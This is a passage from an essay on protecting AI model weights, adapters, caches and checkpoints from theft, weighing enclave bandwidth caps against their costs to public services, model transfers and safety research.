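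| File | Size | Time to copy at 6.3 kB/s | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Cap needed to make it take a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training state beyond the 16-bit weights | 1.2 TB | 6 years | Almost none | 38 kB/s |
| 16-bit weights | 200 GB | 1 year | 3% | 6.3 kB/s |
| 4-bit copy | 51.6 GB | 94 days | 39% | 1.6 kB/s |
| Copy at 1.15 bits per parameter | 14.4 GB | 26 days | 77% | 460 bytes/s |
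| KV cache of a 10,000-token conversation | 3.3 GB | 6 days | 94% | 100 bytes/s |
| Adapter | 105 MB | Under 5 hours | 99.8% | 3.3 bytes/s |

The cap best protects the training state, which a thief can most easily do without, and barely protects the adapter.

A developer should therefore set the cap by the smallest file worth stealing, including any a thief could make inside the enclave, and not by the main weight file. Even if the 14.4 GB copy doesn't exist yet, a thief who could run a compression program in the enclave could create it. Restricting the enclave to signed code makes this harder, so the cap and the code rule work better together.

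The cap has to apply to the combined output of all the places that store the same model. In the earlier inventory, six sites served the running example. If each site had its own 6.3 kB/s cap, a thief with access to all of them could take a sixth of the file from each and finish in 61 days. To make the theft take a full year, the developer would have to limit each site to about 1 kB/s.

Some files are too small to protect with a usable cap on outgoing data. At 3.3 bytes a second, an enclave could send out fewer than two tokens a second, so protecting the adapter this way would make the model useless. The developer could instead allow only plain text in an agreed format to leave automatically and require two people to approve any other file. It could also encrypt adapters with keys that never leave the TEE. Know-how can also be too small to protect with a cap, since, as Thiergart points out,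 a valuable training secret may be only a couple of lines of code.

### What a low cap costs

Whether a developer can accept a low cap depends on who uses the model. At two bytes per token, a cap of 6.3 kB/s allows about 3,200 tokens a second to leave the enclave, or 270 million a day. That would give 1,000 employees 270,000 tokens each a day, more than they could read.

That cap would be far too low for a public service. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) studied caps for a different purpose, to let a country or company prove that its chips were serving customers and not training a new model. They estimated that a group of 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, could send out about 1.4 MB of text a second, more than 200 times the cap in the example. At that rate, a thief could copy the 200 GB weight file in about 40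 hours. A service with 100 such groups behind one shared limit would need about 140 MB/s, and a thief could then copy the file in 24 minutes.

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and chips running a different model would produce text at a different speed. They still show why the SL5 draft's condition is hard to meet for a popular chatbot. Services that produce images may need even more bandwidth. In one of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, traffic from an image generator handling one request every two seconds peaked at around 700 kB/s.

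The SL5 draft mainly addresses a different situation, in which a developer's models do much of its research internally. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the traffic, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before they leave. A powerful model in the enclave could also send out only the plan of an experiment for less capable models outside to carry out.

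Moving the model also becomes slow. A developer would have to wait a year to send new weights from one enclave to another, or carry them on an encrypted drive. The drive avoids the cap entirely, so it needs an escort, an inventory entry and a separately transported key. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites normally exchange very large updates. The draft's only suggestion, which is speculative and applies to reinforcement learning, is to carry the updates between sites once a day on physical media.

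### Giving researchers access

Researchers need many members of the family, often quickly. They compare checkpoints to find out when a skill appeared, test several adapters, and examine versions with and without safeguards. If every comparison took days, they might do less safety research or make private copies to avoid the delay. Thiergart argued in 2025 that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies.

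The copy-resistant interfaces that RAND describes would be enough for much of this work. A researcher could ask for the test scores of 20 checkpoints and receive a few kilobytes of results.

Research on a model's internal vectors is harder to arrange. In the running example, saving one 10,240-number vector per layer for a single token takes 80 × 10,240 × 2 bytes, or 1.6 MB. At 6.3 kB/s, the vectors for one token would take more than four minutes to leave the enclave, and those for a 1,000-token passage about three days. The researcher would have to analyse them inside the enclave, using code tested and signed beforehand. The draft gives researchers more freedom outside the enclaves, where they can experiment quickly with lower-risk models. This works if the smaller models behave enough like the main one.

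### Full weights first, or the whole family

Limited staff and RAND's feasibility argument both favour protecting full weights first. Anthropic, which reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, made a similar choice for ASL-3. It focused the standard on model weights and protected customer data and other intellectual property through its wider security programme.

Focusing protection on weights is a suitable defence against criminals, activists and other attackers who want a model they can run immediately. They may not have the computing power to repair a heavily compressed copy, or be willing to wait years for a second file. ASL-3 was designed mostly to stop these attackers. The standard excluded states that specifically target the company, and insiders who already have, or can request, access to systems that process weights.

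Even this narrower approach has to cover the 4-bit copy, the merged models, the no-refusal version and all their backups, as well as the main file. Like the main file, these work without further training, so leaving them out would give the same criminals an easier target. Thieves who want personal data would look for conversation logs and fine-tuning data instead, so these need strong protection whatever the developer decides about weights.

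Protecting the whole family makes sense when defending against states and well-placed insiders. The SL5 draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an operation could store a base model until a matching adapter leaked, collect caches in the hope of reading them later, or pay for a billion tokens of repair training. An insider might know about a checkpoint that the security team had missed.

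A company that trains adapters for a public base model is an exception to both approaches and should protect the adapters first, whichever attackers it expects.

Most other developers could reasonably adopt these measures in order of cost. A company that expects attacks only from criminals can afford an inventory, inherited protection, expiry dates and separate keys, and these already cover the whole family. Enclaves, very low caps and specially designed chips are worth their cost mainly against states. The task force behind Thiergart and colleagues' draft wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A developer that waits until a state is interested in its models would have to start with buildings and chips that take years to prepare, while its older files remained under the weaker rules.
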